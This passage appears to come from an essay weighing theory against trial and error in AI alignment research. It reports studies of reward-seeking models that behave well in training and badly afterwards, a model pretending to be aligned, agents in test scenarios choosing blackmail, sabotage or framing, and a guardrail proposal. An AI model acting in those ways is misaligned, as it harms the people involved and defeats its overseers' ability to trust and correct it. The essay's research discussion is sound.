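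Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed systems. Most alignment methods, including RLHF and DPO, work by changing the data or feedback a model trains on. To use these methods safely, they argue, researchers need to know how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, made the same case to a wider audience in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, and described the choice of data as the main means of control.

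Proponents of this argument acknowledge that most of the theorems describe a Bayesian posterior as the dataset grows, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Applying the example in the table to real training requires assuming that a network after more steps of gradient descent resembles a posterior after more data. Hoogland treats Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training whose predictions researchers must check on real networks.

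### What the learning coefficient has detected

Some of those checks have succeeded. In 2023, proponents used the free energy formula to predict that training would have stages in which the loss barely changes while the network becomes simpler. They later saw one such stage in small language models and two in transformers trained on linear regression. In 2024, George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used versions of the coefficient to track how the attention heads of a transformer with 3 million weights came to perform different functions during training.

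In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues applied the theory to Raventós and colleagues' regression problem, where some transformers first behave like ridge regression and later specialise in their training tasks. They explained this as a trade-off between complexity and loss, since ridge regression is simpler but the specialised solution has a lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula similarly weighs loss against complexity.

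Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objects that the empirical successes don't validate the theory proper. The way researchers estimate the coefficient makes this easier to understand. They take a trained network with weights $w^*$, sample other weights close to it, usually with a version of Welling and Teh's noisy gradient method, and compute

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb E\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big).$$

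This formula gives a constant times the average rise in loss when noise is added to the weights. It could be a useful measure of how a network is changing even if Watanabe's theorems did not apply to training by gradient descent. The theorems also assume that $w^*$ is a minimum, but researchers often apply the formula to networks that are still training.

Other sceptics have pointed out that large changes in a small network show up on almost any measurement. Proponents reply that the loss alone would not reveal the stages in which it stays flat, and that the usual curvature measures also seem to have missed one of those stages. This is a fair point in favour of the coefficient as an instrument, but it doesn't yet answer the objection about usefulness, because researchers could study each of these networks directly. A correct and surprising prediction about what RLHF does to a language model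 would be much stronger evidence.

So far, singular learning theory has mainly led to the design of measurement tools. The learning coefficient is a technique derived from the theory, without which nobody would have chosen to scale by $n/\log n$. Developers have not adopted the technique as a standard part of alignment training.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more direct use of Bayesian inference in 2025. Their Scientist AI would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the data and give each a probability. Another part would answer questions by averaging over the theories, as in a posterior predictive distribution. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to build it.

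One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.95 and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while a rival has a probability of 0.05 and implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action if it used this average, but would allow it if it used only the most probable theory.

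The proposal's strongest support is mathematical. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues derived upper bounds on the true probability of harm by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. With enough data, the true theory becomes at least about as probable as its rivals, so a sufficiently cautious search won't miss the harm that theory predicts. The bounds require the true theory to be among those the system considers, and someone has to specify what counts as harm. The paper lists several open problems that must be solved before the bounds can serve as a practical guardrail.

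The posterior over theories, like the posterior over a network's weights, is impossible to compute exactly. The plan is to train a network to approximate it, much as a prior-data fitted network approximates a posterior predictive. In 2023 Edward Hu, Bengio and colleagues fine-tuned language models to sample chains of reasoning in proportion to their posterior probability, which helped the models learn from few labelled examples. This result is encouraging for the approximation method, but it doesn't test the safety claim. Nobody seems to have published a test of the complete design on a frontier model.

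Prior-data fitted networks are a reason to take the plan seriously because they show that a system designed around a Bayesian goal can beat well-tuned competing methods. But their designers could train them on millions of generated tables and check the results on real ones. A guardrail would have to judge rare and unfamiliar dangers correctly, and there are few examples to test it on.

### How traits spread in training

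A newer line of theory starts from reinforcement learning as developers practice it. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits of a model become more common during training. They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, which breaks the change in a trait into the separate pressures that cause it, and report testing it on several training pipelines. Qualitative arguments now dominate the subject, and they want measurements to give researchers a common basis for comparing and testing those arguments.

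*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a text $x$ has trait score $s(x)$ and selection multiplies its frequency in proportion to $f(x)$, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar s=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,s)}{\mathbb E[f]}.$$

The full equation has a second term for changes that selection doesn't cause. A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and only correctness earns a reward, but 60% of the correct answers flatter the user, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39, as in the example with $\beta=0.5$, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to about 58%. In a simplified model that chooses from a fixed set of actions, the researchers found that traits correlated with reward became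 more common and traits negatively correlated with it became rarer, as expected. They then tested how accurately the equation tracks traits in small language models during reinforcement learning.

The selection term is also Bayes' rule in different notation. If $f$ is a likelihood, then $\mathbb E[f]$ is the evidence and $\Delta\bar s$ is the posterior average of $s$ minus its prior average. This framework could therefore be described as Bayesian too, but it came from evolutionary theory, and the Bayesian description would add nothing to it.

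*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model that van der Weij commented on, shows what such a theory might predict. It concerns reward-seeking, where a model chooses actions by reasoning about how to get a high reward, instead of just learning actions that happen to earn one. A reward-seeker may behave well in training and badly afterwards. In the toy model, a skill specific to one training environment improves only with practice there or in similar environments, whereas reasoning about rewards can improve with practice everywhere. More varied training therefore favours reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about rewards transfers well and gives the model some advantage. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail. When both quantities are plotted on log scales, the boundary between where it prevails and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

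The toy model assumes, among other things, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is reasoning about rewards. Its author calls this "probably pretty unrealistic" and warns readers not to take the details too seriously. But the toy model makes a prediction that developers could test. The author proposes starting with simple experiments on language models, measuring how well each skill transfers and comparing the results with the theory.

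The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. The later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute a theory about variety in training, because Olmo's training may have been less varied. But it does show why the theory should be quantitative, since a prediction that can fit any result by assuming some amount of variety is too vague to guide anyone.

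### Gains found by experiment

Meanwhile, Anthropic was improving its models' behaviour by trial and error. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from three tests in which an AI agent in a fictional company can achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. The table shows how often the model still misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

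| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked best, although they look the least like the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its alignment. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19%. They learned how much this step mattered by removing the steps one at a time, not from a theory.

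The researchers did use Bayesian vocabulary in their explanation. They suspected that when the safety training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on its "pretraining prior", the expectations about AI behaviour it had picked up from its original training text, including science fiction. In line with this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. They then trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and misbehaviour fell. With a large set of such stories and documents about the constitution, the rate of blackmail dropped from 65% to 19%.

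So an informal idea about priors led to an unusual technique that worked, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Most of the other Bayesian readings of existing methods used more mathematics and had less effect. But Kutasov and colleagues used the prior as a metaphor. They computed no prior or posterior, and anybody who thinks that models imitate what they read might have had the same idea.

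### Two ways to read the record

Sceptics of alignment theory can point to the history of deep learning. A researcher with a new form of dropout could find out within hours or days whether it lowered the test error. Even with such quick feedback, practice usually came before Bayesian theory, and well-tuned baselines often matched the techniques that theorists derived. In alignment it is much harder to tell whether something has worked, so a mistaken theory could persist for longer. On this view, people who want safe systems should do more work like that of Kutasov and colleagues.

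However, theory had less influence than trial and error partly because feedback was quick. MacKay's evidence framework, for instance, lost its main advantage once held-out data were plentiful. Nobody has a validation set for the behaviour of systems that could deceive or overpower the people testing them. The historical record comes from conditions that favoured trial and error, so it probably understates what theory could add where trials are impossible.

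A history of reinterpretations also has a selection effect, because it includes only methods that existed before their explanations. It therefore can't show how often theory comes first. To estimate that, one would have to follow a sample of theories from the start, including those now forgotten, and count how many led to something useful. Prior-data fitted networks would be a success, but nobody knows how many failures there would be.

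Defenders of theory argue that safety requires it. Hoogland compares AI today with steam engines in the early 1800s, which engineers had improved by tinkering. After a boiler explosion on a steamboat in Norwich killed 10 people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics, which explained what the engineers had been doing, came decades later. Hoogland thinks AI is at the committee's stage, and likens tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests. Some failures will get past any such test, because a model that is only pretending to be aligned behaves exactly like an aligned one until it has a reason to stop. Telling them apart would require knowing what happens inside them and how training produced it.

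The comparison also supports the sceptics. The committee based its recommendations on experience with engines, without needing thermodynamics. The theory later proved better at explaining an engine's efficiency than at predicting when a particular boiler would burst, which depends on the strength of the metal. Physicists also developed it with engines and gases they could measure as often as they liked. If the dangerous AI systems are the ones nobody can safely test, a theory of those systems will lack the evidence that made thermodynamics reliable.

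The need for predictions also doesn't make the available ones trustworthy. A safety theory has to work in conditions unlike those in which it was tested, and Bayesian accounts of deep learning have been weak there. Smith and Le's rule relating batch size to dataset size held on a small network but was little help in larger experiments, and the best available samples from a posterior did no better than a single ordinary network on corrupted images. The second result is a particular problem for a theory that uses the posterior as a stand-in for gradient descent, because the two behaved differently on the kind of unfamiliar input that matters for safety.

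Experiments have the same weakness. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the tests lowered the measured misbehaviour without improving the results of separate audits. Someone who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem was solved. They discovered this by experiment, which supports the sceptics, but they could do so only because they had other tests that the model hadn't trained on. Defenders worry about cases where no such test exists.

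Much of the disagreement is about how the untestable cases relate to the testable ones. If behaviour changes gradually as models become more capable, researchers can extrapolate from experiments on weaker models, and theory mostly adds precision. If it changes suddenly, extrapolation fails, and a theory that predicts where the change will occur would be extremely valuable. Singular learning theory describes sudden changes, which is one of the better reasons to keep working on it. So far, researchers have tested those descriptions mostly on small networks in which they could observe the changes directly.
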